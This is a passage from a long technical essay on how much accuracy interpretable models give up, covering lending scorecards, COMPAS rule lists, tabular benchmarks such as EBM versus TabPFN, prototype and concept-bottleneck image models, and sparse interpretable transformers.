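The most troubling problem is that the features can change with the random numbers used to start the autoencoder's training. If two runs on the same network produce different features, some of them may reflect the autoencoder rather than the network. Barez and colleagues say it is unclear whether current methods are good enough to catch the dangerous failures that behavioural tests miss. This approach also depends on networks having steps that people could understand. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call this assumption the principle of explanatory optimism and present it as a conjecture.

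### When a demand for explanation restricts the model

Post-hoc explanation avoids any loss of accuracy only if the lender can accept whatever explanation his best model allows. Once somebody sets a standard for the explanation, some models may fail it, as when the hospital wants a reliable confidence interval for every prediction. Fazelpour adds that the theory behind these intervals is firmer for linear and logistic models partly because they make strong assumptions about how the data arise. If those assumptions are wrong, the hospital gives up accuracy and still doesn't get reliable intervals. It may also have more models to choose from as methods for neural networks improve.

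A regulator might instead require attributions that correctly predict the effect of changing an input. Linear models meet this standard. Bilodeau and colleagues note that every method they tested recovers a linear model's behaviour exactly. For richer models, the lender could run the model many times on changed inputs. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 runs are enough to detect, with over 90% probability, whether a model is sensitive to small changes in ten inputs. But this guarantee assumes a known limit on how steeply the model's output can change. Without one, a sharp spike could lie between two tested values, so the lender can offer the guarantee only by choosing a model that obeys such a limit.

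Demands of this kind don't always favour the models that people find easiest to read. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* cites work showing that computing SHAP values can be NP-hard even for logistic regression. A rule requiring exact SHAP values within seconds could therefore exclude some models that a loan officer can follow.

The effect is easiest to calculate when the rule requires a simple surrogate to fit the model well. Suppose a yes-or-no model f is allowed only if some interpretable model g agrees with it on all but a share η of cases. The two error rates can then differ by at most η, so

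R(f) ≥ R(g) − η ≥ (lowest risk among interpretable models) − η.

Suppose the best scorecard misjudges 15% of borrowers, and a rule requires a lender's model to agree with some scorecard on at least 98% of them. Every permitted model then misjudges at least 13%. A lender whose best ensemble misjudges 10% would have to give it up and accept an error rate at least three points higher. The rule restricts the lender to models that are nearly scorecards, even though it sounds like a demand for explanation, and a permitted black box can improve on the best scorecard by at most two points.

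A rule about local surrogates can be strict or exclude no models at all, depending on how large a neighbourhood it covers. Suppose the rule requires that some linear formula come within two points of the model on every record covered. If it covers all four records in the loan example, the ensemble fails, because even the best linear formula is four points off on at least one of them. A model that added the effects of debt and late payments would pass, so the rule would push the lender towards additive models. If the rule covers only the applicant's own record and the two that differ from it in one input, every model passes, because a linear formula with three adjustable numbers can fit three such records exactly. With numerical inputs and a very small neighbourhood, the rule might exclude nothing, because many neural networks are made of flat pieces joined at edges and are exactly linear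 close enough to almost any applicant.

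## The measured accuracy gap on tabular data

Only measurements on real data can show how much less accurate the best interpretable model is than the best black box. Rudin claims that there is often no significant difference on tabular data with meaningful columns, provided analysts prepare the data well. On a fixed version of her New York manhole data, the algorithms differed by at most 1%. Her longest example is the prediction of criminal reoffending.

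### Three rules against COMPAS

American courts use COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) in bail and parole decisions. It estimates how likely a person is to be arrested after release, using more than 130 pieces of information about that person. The company that sells it keeps the formula secret. Rudin compares it with a rule list that a computer found:

- If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict arrest within two years.
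- Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three past offences, predict arrest.
- Otherwise, if the person has more than three past offences, predict arrest.
- Otherwise, predict no arrest.

The algorithm behind the list, CORELS (Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists), minimises a combination of training errors and number of rules, much like the optimal tree searches. It took less than a minute to find the best list for records from Broward County, Florida. Rudin reports that, on these records, COMPAS and the rule list have similar rates of predicting arrests that never happen and of missing arrests that do.

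This comparison is weaker evidence than it seems about how much accuracy interpretable models lose, because COMPAS may not be a complicated model. Experts designed it without a standard learning algorithm, and Rudin infers from its documentation that people could understand it if the company published it. The result shows that keeping the model secret did not make it more accurate. Rudin also reports that standard machine learning methods and interpretable ones predict reoffending about equally well, for many definitions of reoffending and many types of crime, which is more direct evidence about the trade-off.

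Equal accuracy also means less when all the models predict poorly. Suppose that 45% of released people are arrested again, and that COMPAS and the rule list are each right 65% of the time (the figures are invented). Predicting "no arrest" for everybody would be right 55% of the time, so both models are only ten points better than that. The tie would suggest that COMPAS gains little from its extra questions, but not that three rules are the best anyone could do, since a model with more informative inputs might beat both. The two models could also disagree about as many as 70 of every hundred people, because each makes 35 mistakes per hundred. A court that switched models could therefore keep the same accuracy and still change the prediction for most defendants.

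A long questionnaire can also make a model less accurate in use than in testing. Rudin points out that if staff enter 1% of the answers wrongly, more than half of all COMPAS questionnaires will contain a mistake. If each questionnaire has 130 entries and errors are independent, about 73% will contain a mistake, compared with 3% for a rule list that needs only age, sex and past offences.

The disputed inference that COMPAS depends on race came from a linear formula that ProPublica fitted to the scores. Race had a weight in this formula even though the formula also included age and criminal history. Rudin objects that COMPAS seems to be non-linear, in which case race could get a weight in the linear formula without being an input to COMPAS.

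Suppose, for example, that a secret score depends only on age, and is 8 for 20-year-olds and 2 for people aged 30 or 40. There are equal numbers of people of each age, and group A makes up 60% of the 20-year-olds but only 20% of each older group. A straight line in age can't fit the sudden drop from 8 to 2. The best-fitting linear formula in age and group therefore adds about 0.7 points for members of group A, because membership helps to identify the 20-year-olds.

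Rudin's objection claims only that COMPAS might not use race. Anyone could settle the question by reading the formula if the company released it. Comparing the two groups' false alarm rates requires only the predictions and the outcomes, but it doesn't reveal which inputs produced the predictions.

### Sixteen interpretable methods

In a larger comparison, *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) tested interpretable methods on 216 real data sets from the Penn Machine Learning Benchmark, a public collection. The outcome was a number in 137 of them (regression) and a yes-or-no label in 79 (classification). Their count of sixteen methods, nine for regression and seven for classification, includes four methods twice because they appear in both groups. For each method and data set, they made four splits, each with half of the cases for fitting, a quarter for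 choosing the method's settings and a quarter for testing. They limited ordinary decision trees to six levels to keep them readable.

In regression, the explainable boosting machine (EBM) ranked first. An EBM is a GAM whose curves come from boosted trees. The algorithm cycles through the inputs many times. At each step, it fits a very small tree to the remaining errors using one input, then adds a fraction of that tree's output to the model. Adding up all the trees for one input, such as age, gives that input's curve. Most EBMs also include a few terms for pairs of inputs, which an analyst can plot as heat maps.

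Symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula, was in the next group, and linear models were near the bottom. Billa and colleagues measured accuracy here by R², the share of the variation in the outcome that a model accounts for. R² is 1 for a perfect model, 0 for one that does only as well as always predicting the average, and negative for one that does worse.

The methods had no stable ranking on classification tasks. EBMs had a slight lead and naive Bayes, a simple method that treats the inputs as independent within each class, did badly, but the other methods' scores overlapped heavily. Billa and colleagues also tried to predict which method would do better on a data set from properties such as its size and the overlap between classes, which worked for regression but not for classification. Predicting loan default is a classification task, so a lender who wants an accurate interpretable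 model has to try several methods.

The same comparison included an exact search for small trees. On these data sets, its trees were much smaller than those built one fork at a time, and so easier to read, but they were very slightly less accurate and took roughly a hundred times as long to fit.

Billa and colleagues' results show how much an estimate of the gap depends on which interpretable model the analyst chooses for the comparison. An analyst who compares a neural network with linear regression will often report a larger gap than one who compares it with an EBM. The results don't measure the gap itself, because the study tested no black boxes.

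### Additive models against black boxes

Jia, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models*, did compare EBMs with black boxes. They used small data sets, with fewer than 2,000 cases and fewer than ten inputs. On the regression sets from the Penn collection, they ranked six models by average absolute error:

| Model | Average rank (1 is best) |
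|---|---|
| TabPFN (a pre-trained neural network) | 1.63 |
| EBM with four chosen interactions | 2.26 |
| XGBoost (boosted trees) | 3.30 |
| Linear regression | 4.33 |
| GAM with smooth curves and the same four interactions | 4.65 |
| Decision tree | 4.78 |

The EBM did better than XGBoost, one of the most widely used black boxes for tabular data, but Jia and colleagues used another black box, TabPFN, to choose its interaction terms. The usual procedure for choosing these terms considers only pairs of inputs. Jia and colleagues instead fitted TabPFN to the data, used a post-hoc method to find groups of inputs that jointly affected its predictions, and gave the EBM the groups that turned up most often. In data on 1,538 used Fiat 500s, this approach found that the geographic pattern of prices differed between sport models and others, which an EBM can represent only with a three-input term.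 A mistake by the post-hoc method does less harm here than when the method is used to explain a loan refusal to a borrower. It may add a useless term to the EBM, but the EBM's curves and maps still describe how it predicts.

EBMs trail the best methods on larger data sets. *TabArena* (2025) introduced a public leaderboard for tabular methods, with data sets of up to 100,000 training cases. The table shows its results for tuned methods, with several fitted versions of each combined.

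| Method | Elo | Improvability |
|---|---|---|
| RealMLP (neural network) | 1569 | 6.4% |
| LightGBM (boosted trees) | 1532 | 8.3% |
| CatBoost (boosted trees) | 1489 | 7.6% |
| XGBoost (boosted trees) | 1446 | 9.1% |
| TabPFNv2 | 1414 | 8.3% |
| EBM | 1292 | 14.4% |

Elo ratings come from chess and depend only on which model wins each comparison. In *TabPFN-3* (2026), a 400-point lead corresponds to ten wins for every loss. LightGBM's 240-point lead over the EBM therefore corresponds to winning about four comparisons in five.

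Elo ignores the size of each win, which improvability measures. A method's improvability is the percentage by which the best method's error on a data set is lower than that method's, averaged over data sets. If the averages applied to a single data set where the best method had an error of 10, LightGBM's error would be 10.9 and the EBM's 11.7. So the EBM loses four times in five, but its error is about 7% higher than LightGBM's. For yes-or-no outcomes, the leaderboard bases error on how well a model ranks cases rather than how many it gets wrong, so a lender can't use it to work out how many more borrowers an EBM would misjudge.

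Improvability also overstates what a lender could gain, because the best method differs from one data set to the next and the lender has to choose a method before seeing the test results.

Average ranks, like Elo, don't reflect the size of each win. If one model beats another by a tenth of a point on nine data sets and loses by twenty points on the tenth, it has the better average rank but the worse average score. The EBM's lead over XGBoost in the small-data comparison may therefore consist of many tiny wins.

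### When tuning decides the result

Most learning methods have settings, such as the number of trees or the size of each correction, and the effort an analyst puts into choosing them affects the result. For example, Kraus and co-authors found that their GAM built from neural networks could outperform EBMs. Billa and colleagues, who usually found the reverse, attribute the difference to the earlier study's settings, which allowed the EBM no interaction terms.

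Unequal tuning does not explain the EBM's position on TabArena. CatBoost with default settings has an Elo of 1432 and an improvability of 9.0%, well ahead of the tuned and combined EBM. Tuning and combining lowered the EBM's improvability only from 16.0% to 14.4%.

Unequal tuning could make additive models look worse than they are in another large comparison. In *Rethinking GA2Ms*, Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues (2026) built a GAM with smooth curves for single inputs and smooth surfaces for every pair of inputs. They tested it on TALENT, a benchmark of 300 data sets with published results for about thirty other models. It ranked 11th of 29 in regression and 7th of 32 in both two-class and multi-class classification. They did not tune it for individual data sets, whereas the other models were tuned extensively. They also coded categories such as occupation as evenly spaced numbers,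 which probably made their model less accurate.

Despite its good rank, the additive model lost by a wide margin on some datasets. On kin8nm, a regression dataset from a simulation of a robot arm, its R² was 0.611, compared with 0.824 for LightGBM. The additive model already had a term for every pair of inputs, so a likely cause is that the arm's movement depends on more than two joint angles at once.

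### Where the gap is small and where it is large

*XNNTAB* (Elhadri, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2025) tests simple models and black boxes on seven varied data sets. The table compares the better of logistic regression and a decision tree with XGBoost. The scores are macro F1, which is the average of the F1 scores for each class and has a maximum of 1. A class's F1 score combines the share of predictions of that class that are correct with the share of the class's members that the model finds.

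| Data set | Cases | Better simple model | XGBoost | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Churn (customers who leave) | 10,000 | 0.735 | 0.750 | 0.015 |
| Credit_g (credit risk) | 1,000 | 0.701 | 0.716 | 0.015 |
| Adult (income) | 48,842 | 0.787 | 0.815 | 0.028 |
| Spambase (spam email) | 4,601 | 0.921 | 0.957 | 0.036 |
| Car (car ratings) | 1,728 | 0.932 | 0.974 | 0.042 |
| Covertype (forest types) | 581,012 | 0.844 | 0.942 | 0.098 |
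| Gesture (phases of a gesture) | 9,873 | 0.448 | 0.638 | 0.190 |

Sample size accounts for part of this pattern. More data reduce a flexible model's estimation error, so the gap should be small with 1,000 credit records and larger with half a million forest plots. The gap is also smaller in the small-data comparison of EBMs with XGBoost than in the TabArena results. But sample size does not explain why the gap is more than twelve times as large on Gesture as on Churn, since the two datasets have almost the same number of cases.

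The form of the relationship between inputs and outcome matters more in that pair. Gesture has 32 numerical inputs that describe a person's movements, and each means little without the others. Logistic regression, which adds up separate effects, scores 0.224 there. It also does poorly on Car, scoring 0.358, but a decision tree scores 0.932. A test that used logistic regression as its only interpretable model would therefore show a huge loss of accuracy on Car, mostly because it used the wrong kind of simple model.

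Jia and colleagues used artificial data to isolate the effect of interactions between inputs. They generated 10,000 cases with fifteen inputs, fitted a decision tree to them and replaced the original labels with the tree's predictions, so that the labels contained no noise. TabPFN reproduced these labels more accurately than an EBM for trees of one to ten levels. Deeper trees combine more inputs on each branch, and an EBM with only single and paired terms can't represent such combinations exactly.

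Noise reduces the gap, as one would expect from the argument about large sets of good models. Even XGBoost is far from a perfect score on Churn and Credit_g, probably because the outcomes are noisy, but it comes close on Spambase, Car and Covertype. On those three datasets, the simple models fall short of a perfect score by roughly two to three times as much as XGBoost does, although the gaps look modest in points. On Credit_g the ratio is only 1.05.

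The comparison included no GAM or EBM, so these figures can't show how much of the gap a better interpretable model would close. Elhadri and colleagues' own model, XNNTab, which they describe as fully interpretable, scores 0.634 on Gesture and 0.878 on Covertype.

### When new cases differ from the training data

A test set drawn at random from the same records as the training data overstates how accurate a model will be on later data if the model relies on peculiarities of those records. A lender's borrowers, for example, change after a recession or when it moves into a new region. An additive model might predict better for the new borrowers. If it has learned the effects of age and income separately, it can combine them for a young high earner even if the training data included few such people.

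Dimitriadis and colleagues tested this by holding out a region of each data set. A search algorithm looked for a connected region of the inputs whose cases a simple model could not predict after training on the rest. They then trained their additive model and LightGBM on the remaining cases and tested both on the held-out ones. They did this for 40 regression data sets with purely numerical inputs and kept 22 for the final comparison. They dropped data sets on which both models failed in the held-out region, both succeeded there, or neither had predicted well in the first place.

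Both models' scores fell on all 22, and the additive model's fell less on 18. On average, its R² dropped by 0.247 less than LightGBM's (95% confidence interval 0.048 to 0.488). On treasury-rate data, the additive model's R² fell from 0.995 to 0.904, while LightGBM's fell from 0.992 to −0.275.

Two data sets, treasury and laptop prices, account for more than 60% of the additive model's total advantage. Its median advantage is 0.12, half the mean. The laptop data should arguably be excluded, because the supplementary results show both models scoring below zero in the hole, which was grounds for exclusion elsewhere.

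The exclusions matter even more, because adding back two data sets about computer activity would turn the additive model's average advantage of 0.25 into a disadvantage of more than 13. On these data sets, both models had an R² of about 0.98 on ordinary test cases. In the holes, LightGBM fell to between −5 and −6, whereas the additive model fell to −111 on one and −232 on the other. Excluding cases where both models are useless is reasonable if the aim is to compare useful models. But the difference between a bad prediction and an absurd one would matter a great deal to a hospital that can't tell in advance whether a patient lies in such a hole. Trees rarely produce absurd values because they predict from averages of outcomes in the training data, whereas a smooth curve can rise steeply where there are no data to constrain it.

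In a different test, Billa and colleagues trained regression models on data that left out a quarter of the range of outcomes, such as the most expensive houses, then tested them on that quarter. EBMs, symbolic regression and the neural GAM stayed at the top of the ranking, while decision trees and polynomial formulas did relatively worse. The test included no black-box models, so we can't tell whether interpretability helped.

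The evidence that additive models have an advantage under distribution shift therefore comes mainly from one model, one competitor and 22 regression datasets. Analysts can at least check in advance where a curve bends without any training cases to support it, by plotting each curve over a histogram of the training data, as Dimitriadis and colleagues do.

### Have tabular foundation models reopened the gap?

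For years, boosted trees were the strongest black-box models on tabular data, but tabular foundation models now challenge them. The first of these, TabPFN, is a neural network trained on many artificial data sets. A lender, for example, can give it past loans together with a new application, and it predicts the outcome in one pass, without further training. It relies on what it learned from the artificial data sets about how inputs and outcomes tend to be related.

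Prior Labs, which develops TabPFN, reports in *TabPFN-2.5* (2025) that this version handles up to 50,000 cases and 2,000 inputs, substantially outperforms tuned tree models on TabArena, and matches a complex ensemble that takes four hours to tune. *TabTune* (2025) reports that such models are typically two to four percentage points more accurate than boosted trees, averaging about 85–88% against 83–86%. A lender who switched from boosted trees would therefore typically misjudge two to four fewer borrowers in every hundred.

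*TabPFN-3.5* (2026) reports further progress, with an improvability of 0.9% for the strongest version, down from 9.8% for the older TabPFN-2.6. On regression data, the figures are 6.2% and 13.5%, so the newest version is still well short of the best available method on some data sets. The developer ran these tests on its own product.

The gap between additive models and the best black boxes on these benchmarks has probably widened since 2025, because the black boxes have improved and the EBM has changed little. A later TabArena ranking in *TabAbax* (2026) gives the tuned and combined EBM an average rank of 65 among 99 entries and an improvability of 16.4%. The rank exaggerates how many distinct methods are ahead, because many of the entries are variants of the same method with different settings. The EBM still wins about a third of its comparisons.

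The new models are also harder to interpret than the ones they replace. According to *TabPFN Through The Looking Glass* (2026), very little is understood about how they compute predictions, though its experiments found interpretable structure inside TabPFN. To make predictions faster, Prior Labs can convert TabPFN-2.5 into a smaller neural network or a tree ensemble that keeps most of its accuracy, but even the tree ensemble is a black box.

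Some researchers use the same approach to build interpretable models. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) describes GAMformer, a foundation model that reads a data set and produces the curves of a GAM in one pass. The paper also describes making each prediction depend explicitly on past cases, so that a doctor can see which earlier patients it is based on. These methods, along with using TabPFN to choose interaction terms, could bring some of the gain to models that people can read. GAMformer's output is still a GAM, though, so it can't represent interactions that its terms leave out.

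### Interpretable models that nobody can read

The gap in each comparison depends on which models the analysts accept as interpretable. The additive model on TALENT has a curve for each input and a surface for each pair of inputs, so 30 inputs produce 30 curves and 435 surfaces, and 100 inputs produce 100 curves and 4,950 surfaces. A loan officer can still look up any single term, which makes the model decomposable in Lipton's sense, but nobody could keep all 465 plots of the 30-input model in mind or notice that twenty of them partly cancel out. Dimitriadis and colleagues found that curves alone did not do as well on the data sets they tried, so part of the model's accuracy comes from the surfaces that make it hard to read.

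XNNTab has a similar problem. It is a neural network whose last layers turn each case into a list of features and add up their weighted values. A separate algorithm then looks for a short rule that describes the cases in which each feature is strongly active. One rule for the income data is roughly "unmarried, at most 37 years old and fewer than 12 years of education". On Spambase, an average of 3.3 features are active for each decision, few enough for a person to check in a minute. On Covertype the average is 115, so at 2.2 conditions per rule, explaining the prediction for one plot of forest takes about 250 conditions.

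The rules are also incomplete. That income rule covers only 61% of the training cases in which its feature is strongly active, and the algorithm finds no rule for some features. The weighted sum is exact, but the meaning of its terms comes from a post-hoc explanation with limited fidelity. XNNTab is therefore not evidence that a fully readable model matches a black box on Covertype. The best readable alternative in the same test was a decision tree, which was ten points behind XGBoost.

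Billa and colleagues chose not to compare readability across different kinds of model because they know of no objective way to do it. They compared models only within a family, for example by counting the leaves and splits in two kinds of tree. Kruschel and co-authors tried a common scale in a 2025 comparison on twenty data sets, where GAMs were about as accurate as black boxes. They scored models on properties such as additivity, smoothness and sparsity. Decision trees scored low, which Billa and colleagues call counter-intuitive, since a small tree is one of the few models a person can work through by hand.

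A lender who wants to know how much accuracy an interpretable model would lose on their own data can avoid some of these problems by limiting the model's size first. The limit might be ten single-feature curves and three feature pairs, or a tree with at most sixteen leaves. The lender then tunes the best model within that limit as carefully as the black box and compares the two on new cases. If the interpretable model misjudges 16 borrowers in a hundred and the black box misjudges 15, the gap is one percentage point. If the lender instead adds terms until the two scores match, the measured gap is zero, but the model may no longer be readable.

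## The measured cost in image and language models

A lender can learn something from a single column in a table of loans, since a debt ratio above half of income is a bad sign in almost any borrower. A photograph instead consists of brightness values for thousands of pixels, and a rule such as "if pixel 5,012 is dark, predict husky" would fail if the camera moved slightly. Seet, Bozenhard and Osterman (2026), in *Enhancing AI Interpretability through Localised Architectures*, point out that swapping two columns of a table loses no information. Pixels and words carry much of their information in their order and in what is next to them.

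Even the simplest visual part takes more than one pixel. Two neighbouring pixels form an edge when one is light and the other dark, in either order. As with the staircase lamp, the result depends on both inputs together, so a GAM with one curve per pixel can't detect it. Words have a similar problem, since "bad" can count against a film but "not bad" counts for it. Seet and colleagues give this as a reason why decision trees, which test one input at each fork, fall behind neural networks on images and language. Many of these tasks are also close to noise-free, so there is less reason to expect many equally good models with a simple one among them.

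Researchers in these fields therefore seldom look for a short rule over the raw inputs. Some let a network turn pixels into larger parts, then restrict how the model combines them. Others restrict the connections inside the network.

### Prototype networks

ProtoPNet, which Chen, Li and colleagues introduced in *This Looks Like That* (2019), classifies a photograph by comparing patches of it with patches from training photographs:

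1. An ordinary image network divides the photograph into a grid of patches and describes each with a list of numbers.
2. The model compares every patch with a set of prototypes, ten for each class. Training moves each prototype onto a real patch from a training photograph, so a person can look at it.
3. For each prototype, the model keeps the highest similarity it finds anywhere in the photograph.
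4. It adds up the weighted similarities for each class and predicts the class with the highest total.

The last step is a scorecard, but a long one, with 2,000 prototypes for 200 species of bird. The first step is still an unrestricted network.

Chen and colleagues built the model on several image networks and compared each version with the same network without prototypes. These are some of the accuracies on cropped photographs of the 200 species:

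| Underlying network | Unrestricted | With prototypes |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 75.1% | 78.0% |
| DenseNet-121 | 80.5% | 80.2% |
| ResNet-152 | 81.5% | 78.0% |

In these 2019 results, the largest loss was 3.5 percentage points, and one network gained nearly as much. ProtoViT, a 2024 successor built on a newer type of image network, reached about 85% accuracy on the same birds, roughly a percentage point more than its unrestricted counterpart. But larger unrestricted networks had passed 90% by 2021. The prototypes themselves therefore caused little loss of accuracy, but a user who wanted the best available bird classifier would still have had to give them up.

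A prototype may not mean what it appears to mean. The model measures similarity between lists of numbers, while a person judges it by eye. *This Looks Like That... Does It?* (Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues, 2021) showed that these two judgments can disagree. Changes too small for a person to notice, including the effects of ordinary JPEG compression, could substantially alter how well a patch matched a prototype. An explanation such as "this head looks like that head" may therefore be a poor account of why the score was high, even if the heads do look alike.

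A model trained on mammograms can learn from the wrong tissue. In 2021, Barnett, Schwartz and colleagues adapted the prototype method to classify the edges of breast lesions, which radiologists use to judge whether a lesion may be cancer. Radiologists had marked the relevant region in some of the training images, and training penalised prototypes that responded elsewhere. The resulting model highlighted the lesion's edge, while other methods often highlighted healthy tissue. It classified edge types at least as accurately as a black box trained on the same data. The comparison covers one narrow task and a small data set, and the accuracy figures do not reflect the time radiologists spent marking images.

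### Concept bottlenecks

A concept bottleneck model first predicts concepts that people chose in advance, then makes its final prediction from those concepts alone. In *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020), Koh, Nguyen and colleagues predicted a bird's species from concepts such as wing colour, and the severity of arthritis from concepts such as bone spurs in a knee X-ray. They trained the two stages either separately or jointly. In joint training, the network adjusts its concepts partly to improve the final prediction.

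| Model | Knee X-rays, error in severity grade | Birds misclassified |
|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted | 0.441 | 17.5% |
| Concept bottleneck, stages trained jointly | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Concept bottleneck, stages trained separately | 0.435 | 24.0% |

Restricting the second stage to the concepts did not make predictions on the X-rays less accurate. Doctors had long used these features to grade knees, so the concepts contained nearly all the information the second stage needed. On the bird images, the restriction lowered accuracy by 2.4 to 6.5 percentage points, depending on how the model was trained.

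Joint training loses less accuracy partly because the concepts can carry more information than their names suggest. The network outputs each concept as a number between 0 and 1. If it gives 0.81 for "brown wings" on one species and 0.86 on another, the second stage can tell the two apart by a difference that has nothing to do with wings. Researchers call this leakage. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues demonstrated it in 2021 with handwritten digits. They gave a model two concepts, "is a four" and "is a five", and removed all the fours and fives from the data. The second stage still predicted whether a digit was odd or even well above chance. Rounding every concept to 0 or 1 prevents most leakage but usually lowers accuracy.

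Concept labels also take a lot of work, because someone must record the wing colour of every training bird. Oikarinen, Das and colleagues avoided this work in *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023) by having a language model propose the concepts and a model trained on captioned pictures score them. This let them use ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes. Their model classified 72.0% of test images correctly, against 76.1% for the unrestricted network it was built on. The best unrestricted models had already reached about 91%. Without human labels for the concepts, researchers also had less to check their meaning against.

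### Training a language model with few connections

Nobody has a list of the concepts a language model would need, so the main attempts to build an interpretable one have restricted its internal structure instead. These models are transformers, which read text as a series of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predict the next token. In each layer, attention heads copy information between positions in the text, and then a small network called an MLP processes each position separately.

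Single units in these networks are hard to interpret because the networks have more features to represent than units, so they spread each feature over many units, which is called superposition. An early attempt to discourage superposition made the units in a layer compete, so that one strong unit would suppress the others. According to Barez and colleagues, a later step that rescales the layer's values undid this by amplifying the mixture of features that the suppressed units still held at low strength.

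Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, restricted the whole network at once. After every training step, they kept the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. They gradually reduced the share they kept over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero, so each unit was connected to only a few others. They also allowed only about a quarter of the units at each point to be active.

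Gao and colleagues trained the models on Python code and then tested them on twenty small tasks, each a choice between two continuations. In one, the model must close a piece of quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. For each task, an algorithm looked for the smallest set of units that could reach a loss of 0.15 with every other unit frozen at its average value. That loss corresponds to giving the right continuation a probability of about 86%. These units and the connections between them are the circuit for the task. Gao and colleagues treat a model with smaller circuits as more interpretable.

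In one comparison, a sparse model's circuits were roughly 16 times smaller than those of an ordinary dense model that predicted code about equally well.

The circuit for quotation marks has 12 units and 9 connections. One unit responds to any opening quotation mark. A second is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. In a later layer, an attention head uses the first unit to find the opening mark and copies the second unit's value to the end of the text, where that value determines the closing mark. This fully explains how the circuit works, and a person can check the explanation in a few minutes.

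Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It detects opening brackets, averages the result over all the text so far, and compares the average with a threshold. This mechanism led Gao and colleagues to a prediction that a test score alone would not have suggested. A very long list should cause the model to make an error, because the extra text dilutes the average. The model did make this error, as did dense models of similar ability.

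### Moving along the frontier and moving it

With the total number of weights fixed, setting more of them to zero makes the circuits smaller and the predictions worse. Plotting loss against circuit size gives a curve much like the price of interpretability that Bertsimas and colleagues defined.

The trade-off curve also shifts as networks get wider. When Gao and colleagues widened the network but kept the number of non-zero weights the same, predictions improved and circuits got smaller. A wider network has more places to put the same number of connections, and each unit ends up with fewer of them. This doesn't contradict the subset inequality, which ranks sparse networks against dense networks of the same width, not against narrower networks.

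Longer training, by contrast, improved the sparse models' predictions but generally made their circuits larger, so only some ways of making a model more capable leave it as easy to interpret.

### Whether the circuits are really there

A circuit that can do a task by itself may not be the mechanism the full model uses. *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) repeated the experiment on models trained on simple stories. On two of three tasks, sparse models again had smaller circuits than a dense one. On the third, only some sparse models did, and the reduction was smaller.

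Drori then tested the search algorithm on a nonsense task, in which a sentence beginning with a man's name should continue with "is" and one beginning with a woman's name should continue with "when". The model had never learned this, yet about 30 units were enough to do it with over 95% accuracy, compared with about 10 for the ordinary task of choosing "he" or "she". By choosing which units to freeze, the algorithm can apparently assemble behaviour that the full model doesn't have.

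In another test, the model had to choose "him" or "her" to refer to the first of two people in a sentence. Drori searched for circuits using only sentences with one man and one woman, where the rule "pick the opposite of the second person's gender" also works. That rule always fails when both people have the same gender. The full model was right on 81% of such sentences, but many of the circuits were wrong on nearly all of them. These circuits were small and easy to read, but they described a method the model can't have been relying on.

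Drori froze units at zero, whereas Gao and colleagues froze them at their averages, which may give more faithful circuits but larger ones. Gao and colleagues had also found that removing a circuit from the full model badly damages performance on its task. The criticism concerns how circuits are found and leaves open whether sparse training makes networks easier to understand. But it does weaken the figure of 16, because circuit size is a good measure of interpretability only if the model actually uses those circuits.

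### A price in computing time

Gao and colleagues estimate that a sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as a dense model of comparable ability, both to train and to run. This is partly because training is inefficient, leaving many units permanently inactive, and partly because graphics processors get most of their speed from multiplying solid blocks of numbers. On one common chip, the circuits for block multiplication perform about 989 trillion operations per second, and everything else on the chip about 60 trillion. Zeros scattered through a matrix break up the blocks, so the processor either multiplies by zero most of the time or uses its slower circuits. Gao and colleagues expect better software to recover some of the loss, but they think sparse models of this kind can never match dense ones in efficiency. *The difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity,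 and weight sparsity*, a post about the same work, calls the extra computation "a terrible cost" and treats having to train a new model as a drawback accepted in exchange for clean circuits.

For the lender's scorecard, the gap between the interpretable model and its rival was measured in extra mistakes. Here the same kind of gap is measured by how many times more computation an interpretable model needs to match a dense one. As an invented example, suppose a dense language model reaches a loss of 3.0 with one unit of computation, 2.7 with ten units and 2.45 with a hundred, and an interpretable model needs ten times as much computation for the same results. With ten units, a developer can have a dense model at 2.7 or an interpretable one at 3.0, so the interpretable model is less accurate for the same computation. If the developer uses a hundred units, the interpretable model also reaches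 2.7, matching the dense model's accuracy with ten times the computation.

Language models keep improving as developers spend more on them, so extra spending can make up for accuracy lost to interpretability. A lender with 8,000 loans can't do the same. Once its scorecard is the best one available, more computing time won't make it more accurate, and the lender can't buy data on more past borrowers. For a language model, "no loss of accuracy" may only mean that developers spent more, so a comparison has to report both accuracy and spending.

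The loss in accuracy also depends on which part of the network the designer restricts. Barez and colleagues describe work in which researchers retrained finished language models so that each attention head looked at only a few tokens. The models' performance stayed close to the original. This makes the attention patterns readable, but not the calculations in the MLPs.

### A cheaper restriction

Mack, Tou and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers*, put a bottleneck in front of each MLP in their ParityTransformer. The bottleneck works much like a sparse autoencoder but is part of the model from the start. It passes on only the information carried by a few features from a very long list, so the MLP can't act on anything else. A sparse autoencoder fitted to a finished model, by contrast, may miss information that the model uses.

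Such bottlenecks are an old idea, but the list of features takes a lot of memory. In a model with 1.3 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), storing a list for every layer would bring the total to 4.5 billion. Mack and colleagues avoid storing the list by calculating each feature from its position in the list, written as a binary number. Each coordinate of the feature is positive or negative depending on whether certain digits include an even or odd number of ones, which is the parity function from the example of the lamp with many switches. Different positions give patterns that barely overlap. To find the right features quickly, the model searches the list in two or three levels, looking only at the branches below features already selected.

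The model takes longer to train than a dense transformer because it needs more text to predict equally well and more time to process each token. The overall slowdown is the product of these two factors.

| ParityTransformer | Training text needed | Time per token | Overall cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 205 million parameters, two levels | 9.4 times | 1.47 times | about 14 times |
| 205 million parameters, three levels | 9.4 times | 2.06 times | about 19 times |
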